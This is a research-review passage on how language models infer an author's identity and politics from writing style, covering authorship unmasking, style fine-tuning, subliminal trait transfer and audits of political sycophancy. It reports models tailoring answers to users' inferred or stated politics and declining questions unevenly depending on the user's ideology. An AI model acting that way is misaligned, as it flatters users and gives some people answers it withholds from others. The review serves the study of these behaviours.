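Better evidence came in November 2026 from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which used 18,677 texts that were either private or too new for the models to have memorised. Each model received one text at a time, with no web search and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55 percent of 15,136 confidential reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference and gave the right username for 31 percent of recent Reddit comments. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, scored 49 and 17 percent. The anecdotes therefore reflected a real ability, even if many were poor tests of it.

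Desai and colleagues tested how much depended on wording by having Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the meaning.

| Texts | Model naming the author | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews by six researchers | Opus 5.5 and Argon | about 41% | about 15% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 17% | 10% |
| Stories | Argon | 19% | 16% |
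| New research papers | Opus 5.5 | 35% | 31% |

Wording seems to help a great deal in identifying who wrote a review, perhaps because a review is mainly about somebody else's work. It helps little with research papers, where the subject reveals the authors. The division between wording and subject is rough, since a rewrite can keep some of the original style or drop a revealing detail.

Another test started with only the topics of 34 new papers. When Opus 5.5 saw five keywords and had to list two researchers in the area, it named one of the paper's authors 12 percent of the time. With the title and abstract it reached 53 percent, and with the full text 76 percent. The full text adds more of the authors' prose, but also their methods and citations. Citations can be a strong clue. Fable 5.2 named reviewers for public journals 80 percent of the time when they cited their own work and 17 percent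 when they didn't.

The model's familiarity with a person was the best predictor of whether it could identify their writing. Fable 5.2 identified none of the conference reviewers whose names it rated completely unfamiliar, but it correctly attributed 76 percent of the reviews by those it rated most familiar.

The same familiarity lets a model imitate people, as Andreas's theory would predict. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts, asked it to write two comments in the style of each, and then asked it who had written each comment. It named the intended person from at least one imitation for 74 of the 166 accounts (45 percent) that it knew well and had recognised from real comments, and for none of the 149 unfamiliar accounts that it had not recognised. Because Opus 5.5 both wrote and judged the imitations, they might not convince anyone else. Desai and colleagues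 also didn't test whether the imitations expressed the person's opinions.

Most chatbot users have not published enough for a model to recognise them, but it may still place them in a group. Piper gave Claude passages by a friend with little public writing, and it guessed other members of the friend's circle, including Piper herself. She suspects that people pick up stylistic habits from their subculture. Shared topics could also explain the wrong guesses.

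In an older informal test, GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, predicted traits of several hundred ordinary people from about 300 words of each person's dating profile, and its predictions were checked against known answers. It correctly predicted whether the writer had a college education 79 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for always giving the most common answer. For sexual orientation it was correct 67 percent of the time, well below the 93 percent for always answering "straight". Even the education result doesn't show that the model relied on style alone, because people mention their jobs and reading in dating profiles.

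### Training on a style

If models connect styles with authors and authors with opinions, training a model to write in a certain style might change its opinions. In the formula, a style in the prompt changes how probable each author is for one document, while fine-tuning can change these probabilities for every document, including those with no sign of the style.

One informal experiment tested the link between style and viewpoint using the style of Donald Trump's tweets. A researcher took 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them to sound like Trump. The researcher then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4.1 on the rewritten excerpts, the originals and an even mixture of the two. Each model took the Political Compass test ten times. The test places people on a left-right scale and a libertarian-authoritarian scale. The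 model trained on the Trump-style text became significantly more authoritarian, and the mixture had a smaller effect in the same direction.

This experiment comes closer to isolating style than most, because the rewritten and original excerpts share a subject that has nothing to do with current politics. GPT-4o-mini also rated almost all of the rewritten excerpts politically neutral. But its scale ran from left to right, while the model moved towards authoritarianism. A rewrite could add contempt for opponents or praise of strength without making a passage about natural selection sound right-wing. Rewriting the same essay in another aggressive style, one not associated with a famous person, would have been a useful extra control.

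A more basic problem is that Trump is famous. GPT-4.1's training data certainly includes a lot about him, so the model may have recognised him and reproduced the views he is known for along with his punctuation. That would be a good example of author modelling, but it wouldn't show that ordinary differences in style lead a model to express different opinions, because the casual writer who asked about the minimum wage doesn't write like anyone in particular.

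*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning and the phrasing of the questions both affect models' scores, but the political content of the fine-tuning text does not. To interpret a changed score after fine-tuning, researchers therefore need to compare the model with other fine-tuned models. For example, *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* reports that the "coastal" and "southern" models behaved much alike, and that both sometimes defended their new opinions incoherently.

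Some people have used the Trump result to explain why chatbots tend to lean left. They suggest that developers reward a careful, educated style, and that models pick up the opinions of people who write that way along with it. This is plausible, but developers also train models directly on how to handle political subjects, and the Trump experiment can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of style.

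### Slanted economics and pure food

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, has better controls but is mostly about content rather than style. Its main models were trained on 200 economics questions with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers, written in dry academic prose. Training on the slanted answers shifted GPT-4.1's opinions on other political subjects but barely affected its answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious.

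The researchers then rewrote the economics answers in ChatGPT's usual conversational tone, keeping the questions, structure and content. Models trained on these versions moved in the same directions, but less far. The slant in the content was therefore enough to cause a shift, and the tone affected its size. The shift may have been smaller because GPT-4.1 already writes in the conversational tone, so those examples were weaker evidence of a different author. The balanced academic answers also moved the model somewhat to the right, which could be an effect of the prose or of economics as a subject.

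An experiment on food safety was meant to vary only the tone of the training data. One model learned from 100 accurate answers in plain scientific language, and another from the same answers in the voice of a wellness magazine, which described food as "pure" or "compromised". When users expressed dangerous delusions, the original GPT-4.1 scored 0.74 for pushing back, and the wellness model scored 0.58. The wellness model sympathized with a user who blamed a 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, whereas GPT-4.1 had firmly corrected the user.

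Much of the model's apparent increase in credulity on many other subjects may come from its using the wellness voice everywhere and the AI judge marking that voice as credulous. Its score for credulous or "wellness-coded" answers was higher than the plainly written model's by 0.55 on health questions and by almost the same amount, 0.54, on neutral control questions. The drop in pushback is harder to dismiss, although words such as "pure" and "compromised" carry assumptions about food as well as a tone.

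Other results in the paper fit the idea that a model infers an author. Putting five of the economics examples into the original GPT-4.1's prompt produced most of the shift on economics. On other subjects, any shift was usually in the same direction as with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning moved the model further. A model trained on a classical-music snob's answers became hostile to transgender people but moved left on the environment. This combination suggests a particular character more than a general move to the right.

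At least one result doesn't fit the explanation that models infer an author. The right-leaning models also became more likely to choose the right-hand path at a fork and to stir clockwise. Conservative authors don't have those preferences because of their politics, so some of the generalisation must come from cruder associations between words. The researchers say they don't yet know the mechanism.

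*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) separates wording from content more cleanly than either of these experiments, and it found that wording can evidently carry a preference that no reader would notice. A model instructed to love a certain animal paraphrased sentences that had nothing to do with animals, and a second model learned from the paraphrases. The second model's preference for that animal was 19 percentage points higher for dolphins, and 11 points higher for eagles, than that of a model that had learned from a neutral paraphraser. The difference was only 2 or 3 points for elephants and wolves, and the result for owls could have been chance.

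This kind of hidden transfer, which researchers call subliminal learning, may be limited to AI models, though. Earlier experiments found it mainly between models that started from the same base model, and a human author and a language model have no such common origin.

### Traits of the people who give feedback

Developers also train models on feedback. People compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If raters' tastes in style correlate with their opinions, a model might pick up the opinions from ratings of harmless conversations.

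Two researchers tested this with raters from the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico. They kept only conversations in which the raters had not been told to discuss values or controversial subjects. For each country, they trained a separate copy of a small model on about 600 pairs of answers from these conversations, using only pairs in which the rater had clearly preferred one answer. Then they compared each copy's answers on international opinion surveys with those of people in the four countries.

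No copy was reliably closer to the people of its own country. The American and British copies were very slightly closer and the Chilean and Mexican copies very slightly further away, but these differences were all within the margin of error. The ratings had barely affected style either. The American copy used more colons and the British one more question marks, but a classifier using 22 features of style could tell their writing apart only 53 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

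That makes the null result hard to interpret, because if the model hardly picked up the raters' style, the experiment couldn't show whether adopting that style would also have changed its opinions. The model had only half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model, and 600 pairs is little training. Choosing neutral conversations also didn't hold content fixed, because raters in different countries could still chat about different things and prefer different information.

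Feedback from an AI judge can pass a trait to the model being trained. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model that favoured harshness scored a student model's answers, and training made the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The judge scored only text that didn't name the trait, and its preference affected the student only through the scores. The student's description of itself still moved towards harshness by nearly one standard deviation compared with a matched training run, but its choices on an 80-item test changed by at most one percentage point.

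## What a model loses if it may not use style

People who want to keep the link argue that a model barred from using style would predict some things worse. A good predictor does at least as well on average with two pieces of evidence about a person as with one, because it can ignore the second if it is worthless. A rule against using style therefore can't improve its predictions, and makes them worse whenever style reveals something that the content doesn't.

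Ignoring evidence can also be unfair. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a program that ignores gender when it scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, women with a score of seven reoffended less than 50 percent of the time, and men with the same score more than 60 percent of the time. A judge who trusted the score would detain some fairly low-risk women while releasing men who posed a higher risk. Some places, including Wisconsin, therefore use gender-specific scores. If casual and formal writers differ in their views, a model that has to treat them alike makes a similar mistake.

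People leave a good deal of their meaning unsaid, and a listener who knows something about the speaker can fill it in. *Large Human Language Models* (2023), which argues for modelling the people behind texts, cites earlier work in which information about the author helped programs detect sarcasm and tell which side of an issue a writer was on.

The strength of this case depends on how much style adds to what a model already knows.

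### Counting the loss in bits

Suppose half of all writers favour a higher minimum wage and half oppose it, and suppose half write casually and half formally. Without any information about a writer, a model's uncertainty about that person's view is 1 bit, the same as for the toss of a fair coin. If the probability of one view is *p*, the uncertainty is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

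If 60 percent of casual writers and 40 percent of formal writers favour the increase, knowing the style reduces the uncertainty to 0.971 bits. If the shares are 80 and 20 percent, the uncertainty falls to 0.722 bits.

Log loss, the usual penalty for a prediction, is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to what turned out to be true. A model that uses style and gives the likelier view 60 percent has a loss of 0.737 bits when that view is correct and 1.322 bits when it isn't. If the view is correct 60 percent of the time, the average loss is 0.971 bits. A model that may not use style has to give each view 50 percent, so its loss is always 1 bit. The difference of 0.029 bits is the information that style carries about viewpoint.

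Real texts have content as well as style, so the general formula is

loss = H(view | content) − H(view | content, style)

where the bar means "given". For an ideal predictor the equality is exact, because the lowest average penalty it can achieve equals the uncertainty that its evidence leaves.

| Share of a style group holding its likelier view | Uncertainty left | Information lost without style | People misjudged if the model assumes the likelier view |
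|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0 | 50% |
| 55% | 0.993 bits | 0.007 bits | 45% |
| 60% | 0.971 bits | 0.029 bits | 40% |
| 80% | 0.722 bits | 0.278 bits | 20% |

The loss shrinks quickly as the link weakens, roughly with the square of the distance from 50 percent. At 55 percent, about the figure for noun choice among the Polish students, it is less than a hundredth of a bit. The loss on a single word of text is smaller still. In the earlier example, where a missing capital letter raised the probability of "rise" from 0.35 to 0.40, using the cue saves about 0.003 bits on that word, averaged over texts with and without capitals. Training rewards even that saving, but someone reading one answer would never notice it.

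What a model loses also depends on the content. If a writer has already said "I'm a committed Democrat", style adds almost nothing. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to measure what extra evidence adds to a baseline. Applied here, the method is to train one classifier on content and another on content plus style, then subtract the second's log loss from the first's. Comparing a style-only classifier with a content-only one isn't enough, because style could do worse on its own and still supply something that content lacks.

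Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to grammar and sentiment in two older language models, not to politics. They also stress that it measures only the information that a particular kind of classifier can extract. An encrypted letter contains the same information as the original, but a reader without the key can't extract it. Similarly, a stronger model may extract more information from the same commas than a weaker one, and so lose more if it can't use them.

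Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, come fairly close to measuring how much style helps classifiers predict political party. They trained classifiers on 710 texts from a congressional dataset, then had three language models polish the texts while keeping their meaning. The classifiers' average F1 score for party fell from 0.664 to 0.591, compared with 0.490 for random guessing. Polishing therefore removed about 42 percent of their advantage over guessing. For age group it removed about 85 percent, which fits the earlier evidence that many stylistic cues reflect age.

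The 42 percent may be too high, because the classifiers were trained only on the original texts and labelled too many authors as Democrats after the rewriting. New classifiers trained on the polished texts might correct for that and recover some of the accuracy. But polishing also leaves some of a person's style in place, which would make the figure too low. Either way, a good part of the evidence of party in these texts survived the change of wording.

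### What happens to calibration

Without style, a model loses precision but can stay calibrated over the whole population, as in the earlier calibration example, where it predicts 50 percent for everyone. That model is miscalibrated only within each style group, by 10 points with the weaker link (60 percent) and by 30 points with the stronger one (80 percent).

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, use a formula that separates these kinds of error:

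total loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Calibration loss is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. Grouping loss arises when a model gives the same probability to people whose true probabilities differ. Irreducible loss is the uncertainty that would remain even if the model knew the true probabilities. For the model without style, the grouping loss equals the information in style that it wasn't allowed to use. Its three losses, in the order above, are 0, 0.029 and 0.971 with the weaker link and 0, 0.278 and 0.722 with the stronger one, adding up to 1 in each case.

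Grouping loss can be large in a model that looks reliable. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of a cancer predictor that assigns a group of people a 60 percent risk. Sixty percent of them do have cancer, but the rate could be 100 percent in one subgroup and only 20 percent in another.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, explain why this matters for fairness. Suppose a lender gives every member of a poor community that community's average chance of repaying a loan. Its predictions are perfectly calibrated for the community, but it will turn away members who would very probably have repaid. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires probabilities to match outcomes within every sufficiently large group that a given class of computations can pick out. A simple program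 can pick out people who don't use capitals, so a model that met this standard couldn't give them all a probability of 50 percent if the true figure were 60. The paper also shows that correcting a predictor to meet the standard need not make it less accurate.

Calibration within groups is probably the best fairness argument for letting a model use style. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) explains its appeal, which is that predicted probabilities should match actual frequencies in each group, though this generally conflicts with equal error rates. But a calibrated model can still be much more informative about one group than another. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) points out that a predictor could give confident, correct scores to members of one group, give every member of another that group's average score, and still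 be calibrated for both. A model trained on far more formal English than regional dialect could have this problem.

A model that is calibrated within a group can still guess wrong about individual members. If it answers 1,000 casual writers as supporters of the increase because 60 percent of them favour it, it misjudges 400 people. Without style it would have misjudged about 500, so using style prevents about 100 of those 500 mistakes.

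*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* includes a standard rule for deciding when a probability is high enough to act on, based on the good done by being right and the harm done by being wrong. Suppose, with invented values, that slanting an answer towards a person's real view does one unit of good, slanting it towards the wrong view does two units of harm, and a neutral answer does neither. If *p* is the probability that the guess about the person's view is right, slanting is worthwhile only when *p* > 2(1 − *p*), or *p* is above two-thirds, so an 80 percent guess is good enough but a 60 percent guess isn't. Whether slanting an answer does any good is a separate dispute, and if it doesn't, no probability is high enough.

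The comparison with COMPAS also looks weaker here, because a chatbot can give a neutral answer or ask what the user wants to know. A judge has to detain or release each defendant and can't ask which ones will reoffend.

### Whether the link is spurious

Some researchers would object that a model should never have relied on the link, because it is spurious. "Spurious" has several meanings, but in statistics it usually describes a correlation in which neither thing causes the other. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide wouldn't change the light, but the correlation is stable and may still be useful. The link between style and viewpoint would be spurious in this sense if, say, education shaped both a person's punctuation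 and their politics.

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, starts from the statistical meaning but then formally defines a spurious attribute as one that doesn't predict the label at all. By that definition, a cue that is right 60 percent of the time isn't spurious.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, make a much stronger claim. They argue that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single simple feature and the correct label is spurious. Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually accompanies praise, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence and doesn't judge a review by that word alone. Meaning comes from how words combine. With two possible labels, then, a fair test of understanding should satisfy

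P(label | feature) = 0.5

for every single feature. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems.

Real datasets depart from it because the people who create them have habits and blind spots. Gardner and colleagues model this as a person who starts with balanced examples but, with probability *r*, throws out any negative review containing "amazing". Among the remaining reviews with that word, the share that is positive is 1/(2 − *r*), or two-thirds if *r* is 0.5. Collecting more examples in the same way only makes the false pattern statistically clearer. In a well-known dataset of sentence pairs, they found very many words with such patterns. A model fine-tuned on the dataset gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when given a single word strongly associated with that label than when given one that wasn't.

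People can express any opinion without capital letters, so by this argument missing capitals shouldn't affect how a model understands what someone says. But Gardner and colleagues accept that using the word "amazing" helps when the goal is only to classify reviews accurately. Estimating a stranger's politics is that kind of task. Their argument therefore counts against reading a partisan meaning into the casual writer's question, but not against estimating how many casual writers support an increase.

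Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that their definition treats very different correlations alike. Suppose reviewers tend to praise pizza and complain about sushi. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" predict praise. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the sentence positive, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes it negative. "Pizza" is therefore informative about the sentiment even though the sentiment is invariant to it.

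A feature can also affect the label without predicting it. Suppose praise and complaints in a set of reviews each use a negation exactly half the time, so that "isn't disappointing" is as common as "is delicious". Neither the verb nor the adjective then predicts the sentiment on its own, but changing either one reverses it. Eisenstein shows that single features are uninformative only when everything balances this perfectly, which almost never happens in real language. On this analysis, the correlations most worth removing involve features that predict the label but can be changed without affecting what the correct label is. These correlations tend to fail in new settings, because other reviewers may well dislike pizza but are unlikely to use "amazing" to mean bad. Eisenstein argues that identifying them requires knowledge of the subject, because statistics alone can't separate them from other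 correlations.

By this test, style resembles "pizza". If an editor corrected the casual writer's capitals, the writer's opinion of the minimum wage would stay the same. Eisenstein's example treats the text as the cause of the label, whereas an author's views may influence the text or share a cause with it. Either way, the edit would not change the opinion. The conflicting findings about anxious language on Twitter suggest that the link between style and viewpoint is also fragile in the way Eisenstein would expect.

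Whether a model should use style still depends on what it predicts. A model asked what economists have found about employment should give the same answer however the user writes, and if its answer changes with the user's capitals, it has learned something spurious by any reasonable definition. But capitals are real evidence of what a writer will say next, though a model should give them less weight for people unlike those in its training text.

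### Simulating a particular person

Answering questions as a particular person would is the task most likely to need the link between style and viewpoint. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) studied this task in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, with 1,052 American adults who each spoke to an AI interviewer for about two hours. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 received different information about each person and predicted that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on politics, religion, family and other subjects. The researchers withheld the answers it had to predict and removed questions that overlapped too closely with the interview.

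| What the prediction was based on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% |
| A bullet-point summary of the interview | 68.7% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The full interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

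In the most direct test of style, a language model summarized each interview transcript in bullet points that kept the facts but dropped the person's way of speaking. Using the summaries instead of the transcripts lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. The full transcripts had raised accuracy by 9 points over demographics, so the original language accounts for about 8 percent of that gain if the summaries kept all the useful content. They probably lost some, which would make the share smaller. But a neat summary might be easier for a model to use than a rambling transcript, which could hide a larger contribution from style.

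The test was exploratory, and the interviews were spoken, so they contained none of the speakers' own spelling or punctuation. They also lasted two hours and averaged about 6,500 words. Style can add little to a life story of that length, though it might add more to a one-line question to a chatbot. Still, answers to ordinary survey questions, which contain no personal prose, worked as well as the full interview.

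Predictions based on demographics were hardly more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. For 200 of the participants, Park and colleagues also compared the demographic predictions with those of a model that was given no information about the person. The two sets of predictions agreed 75 percent of the time, while the demographic predictions matched the person's actual answers only 61 percent of the time. A model that used style only to guess someone's age, race or education would probably do about as poorly.

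*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that when models predicted people's answers to personality questionnaires from texts those people had written, many predictions stayed close to the population average. Such predictions can have a low average error without capturing anything individual. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. The study concerns personality, so it gives only indirect evidence about political views.

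Explicit information has limits too. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025), Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues asked nine fairly small models to predict whether Debate.org users agreed with various statements. The average F1 score was 50.5 percent with no information about the user, 56.0 with a profile, 56.5 with the user's earlier positions and 57.8 with both. The profiles listed political and religious ideology as well as age and education. On political statements, they were about as useful as earlier positions. The models saw the positions only in a standard form ("I agree with the following"), so the users' writing styles could not affect the predictions.

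### Predicting raters and resolving ambiguity

Developers also want to predict how individuals will judge a text, such as whether they will find a comment offensive. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 people. It predicted ratings of new texts somewhat better when given a rater's age, gender, race and education, and much better when given an identifying number that let it learn that rater's habits. Giving it both made no substantial difference compared with the number alone. Neither kind of information helped with raters who were not in its training data. The demographics had mostly helped with people whose combination of traits was unique, because the combination worked like an identifying number.

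Orlikowski and colleagues didn't give the model anything the raters had written, so style might still help with new raters. But style would have to reveal something other than those four traits, since the model gained nothing from being given them.

In *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026) gave an eight-billion-parameter model an author's earlier texts along with the one it had to classify. With fine-tuning, this improved performance on six of eight tasks, including estimating age and predicting the star rating that went with a review. It didn't help the model identify a tweet's sentiment or its stance on subjects such as abortion and atheism, but those two tasks are a poor test because the typical author in the data had only one tweet. When the researchers put the earlier texts in a prompt without fine-tuning, the results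 were mixed, with a small gain on stance and a small loss on sentiment.

An author's history can clarify an ambiguous text. One tweet complained about foreign aid and family planning without mentioning religion, and the model wrongly classified its author as opposed to atheism. It classified the author correctly when it also had the author's earlier tweets, which criticized religious groups' influence on schools and sex education. In another case, the history misled the model, which predicted one star for a warm four-star review of a Chinese restaurant because the reviewer usually complained.

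In both examples, the useful or misleading evidence was the content of the author's earlier statements rather than their style. Soni and colleagues didn't separate content from style. A reader could have resolved the ambiguity in the tweet just as well from a note that read "critical of religious influence on policy".

Style makes a much larger measured difference in identifying who wrote a text. In the rewriting test by Desai and colleagues, disguising the style of private reviews cut identification of their authors by more than half, and no general description of a person would replace that evidence. A model that couldn't use style would therefore be worse at settling disputes over authorship and at unmasking anonymous reviewers, though most of those reviewers would presumably prefer to stay anonymous.

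## How an inferred viewpoint changes the answers people get

For an inferred viewpoint to change the answer about the minimum wage, a model must infer that viewpoint from the casual writer's style and then answer differently because of it. Researchers have much more evidence about the second step than about the two together, because they usually tell a model something about the user's views and compare its answers.

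A reply can change in tone, emphasis, stance or stated fact. If a model tells the casual writer "yeah, probably a few" and the formal writer "probably a modest number", only the tone differs. If it reports the same findings to both but leads with different ones, the emphasis differs. If it recommends the increase to one and advises the other against it, the stance differs. If it tells one that economists have found large job losses and the other that they have found none, the stated facts differ, and at least one person has been told something false. A model can also answer one person and decline to answer the other.

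Changes of tone need not involve politics. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) reports that models sometimes match the style of the preceding text, much as people do in conversation, though without people's social reasons for doing so. A casual reply to a casual question may be only this kind of style matching.

### Telling a model that you are conservative

Some of the largest effects occur when people explicitly state their party. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used multiple-choice questions of a kind researchers often use to measure a model's politics, and varied only a sentence before the question. One version was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."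 Another said "progressive Democrat", and a third had no introduction.

The researchers took the 500 survey questions that most divided the American parties and checked whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. When users didn't introduce themselves, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70 to 77 percent of questions. When users introduced themselves as conservative, that share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, to between 14 and 43 percent. It rose to between 85 and 93 percent when they introduced themselves as progressive.

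Törnberg and Schimmel also measured the shifts with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how many answers would have to move along the scale, and how far, to turn one set into another. By this measure, the average shift to the right for the conservative was about eight times the shift to the left for the progressive (0.081 compared with 0.010).

They explain the imbalance as a ceiling effect. The models already answer much like Democrats when nobody mentions a party, so they have little room to move further left. Models that started further left moved further right for the conservative (correlation 0.80) and less far left for the progressive (−0.79). The researchers argue that if the models simply held firm left-wing opinions, the most left-leaning ones should have resisted the conservative cue most.

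The ceiling seems to account for much of the imbalance. Using the middle of each range, the progressive introduction moved the share of Democrat-leaning answers a little over half the way to 100 percent, and the conservative one moved it about 60 percent of the way to zero. The correlations are weaker evidence because there were only six models, and a model that starts further left has to shift more to reach the same conservative answer, whatever causes the shift.

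On 30 of the most partisan questions, the researchers also asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. The models picked the Democrats' preferred option 75 percent of the time when the questioner had no introduction, 87 percent when introduced as a progressive and 19 percent when introduced as a conservative. When the researchers asked the models to describe the questioner, 94 percent of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, usually because of the multiple-choice format. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that tests of political bias partly measure how models adapt to the person they infer is testing them. They don't dismiss the left lean, since all six models showed it under the usual test conditions.

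Another possible explanation for the 75 percent figure is that a model may treat the Democrats' option as correct and assume that a researcher wants correct answers. The models also rated the unnamed questioner's politics at 3.9 on average, on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). That is almost exactly the midpoint, which fits poorly with the idea that they were trying to please a left-wing academic.

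The introductions are also ambiguous. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" describes the user, but a model could treat it as a request to answer the way a conservative would. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that following instructions almost certainly contributes to the shift, but argue that it can't be the whole cause, because the models predicted a Democratic answer even when there was no introduction to follow.

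### Loaded terms and biographies

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested less direct cues with their POLI-SHIFT questions, which cover ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Seven of their ten main models were open-weight (anyone can download them) and three were closed. Swapping contested terms, such as "illegal immigrants" for "undocumented migrants", reversed the side that the open-weight models supported in 16.9 percent of matched pairs, compared with 4.2 percent for the closed models.

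The rates varied with the model and the form of the answer. Open-weight models switched sides in 24.0 percent of multiple-choice pairs but only 9.8 percent of pairs with short written answers. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched in 20.9 percent of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite switched in less than 1 percent. Some reversals may be due to chance, since models occasionally contradicted themselves when the researchers repeated a question. But every model's answers moved, on average, towards the side whose terms the question used, which chance wouldn't explain.

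Changing the premise of a question had an average effect of 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for changing its terms. One question was how immigration depresses wages and takes jobs from American workers. A model that answers by listing ways has accepted the premise, but it may not have guessed anything about the person asking. The same may be true when a model responds to loaded terms, since they also carry assumptions.

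The biographies are a better test of how models respond to the user. Each prompt began with a short self-description, such as that of a liberal Black man in his forties who had completed secondary education, and ended with an ordinary survey question. The researchers varied ideology, race, gender, age and education across 2,700 profiles. Depending on the model, answers to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points. Stated ideology accounted for 10 to 37 percent of the variation in stance that the other factors left unexplained. None of the other traits accounted for more than 2 percent.

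Much of what writing style reveals about a stranger is their age, gender or education. These traits hardly affected the models' political answers even when users stated them outright, so a model that used style only to guess them would probably change its political answers very little.

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of a political label and a stated opinion. Thirteen models commented on 450 invented news events. Some prompts described the user as a political type, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", and some included the user's first-person opinion on the event. Some models responded more to labels and others more to opinions, so testing how a model responds to one doesn't show how it responds to the other.

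When the user supplied both a political label and an opinion, the effect was generally smaller than the sum of their separate effects. One would expect this if a model treats them as evidence of the same thing, because a conservative opinion adds little information about someone already labelled conservative. A limit on how far the answers can move would produce the same pattern.

Models don't always change their answers in response to such cues. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, varying the prompts in several ways, including by changing the language and adding counterarguments. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, the stance never changed. In another, GPT-5 agreed that demands for democracy drove the Arab Spring, but took the opposite position when a brief counterargument came before the question.

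### Who gets an answer

These experiments compare the answers models give. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) also examined whether models answer at all. The audit used 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. In most conversations, a scripted user made small talk, revealed an opinion over several messages, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, the users held one of five positions, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Two AI judges decided whether each reply took a position and, if it did, scored it from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

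| System | Replies that took a position on abortion | Average shift towards the user's side per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24% | 1.53 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22% | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15% | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 0.30 |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | no answers to score |

The most conservative and most liberal users are four steps apart, so GPT-5.5's answers to the two groups differed by about three points. Claude's unequal treatment was mostly in how often it took a position, which it did in 35 percent of its replies to strongly conservative users and about 3 percent of its replies to everyone else. A test that scored refusals as neutral would have missed this difference. The shifts for systems that rarely took a position are less certain because they are based on a small and unusual selection of replies (65 in Claude's case).

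Timoneda counts a reply as a refusal if it sets out both sides without choosing one. Many people would call that a good answer to a question about abortion, so a high refusal rate isn't necessarily a fault. But a rate that depends on the user's politics is harder to defend.

Every system moved towards the user's opinion on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, including Gemma, which never took a position on abortion. The systems are therefore able to adapt to a user's opinion, and Timoneda attributes their restraint on abortion to policy, meaning the combined result of developers' training, instructions and filters.

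The most direct test of an inferred viewpoint came at the end of the abortion conversations, when the user asked about access to guns, which hadn't come up before. All six systems could infer from the earlier messages roughly where users stood between conservative and liberal, but only Grok's answers about guns followed the user's views on abortion. Gemma declined every time, and the answers of the other four showed no such pattern.

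A system's behaviour can also change between versions. Grok 3 did not always answer questions about abortion, but when it did, it adapted its answers to both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives.

### The same subject with different reasons

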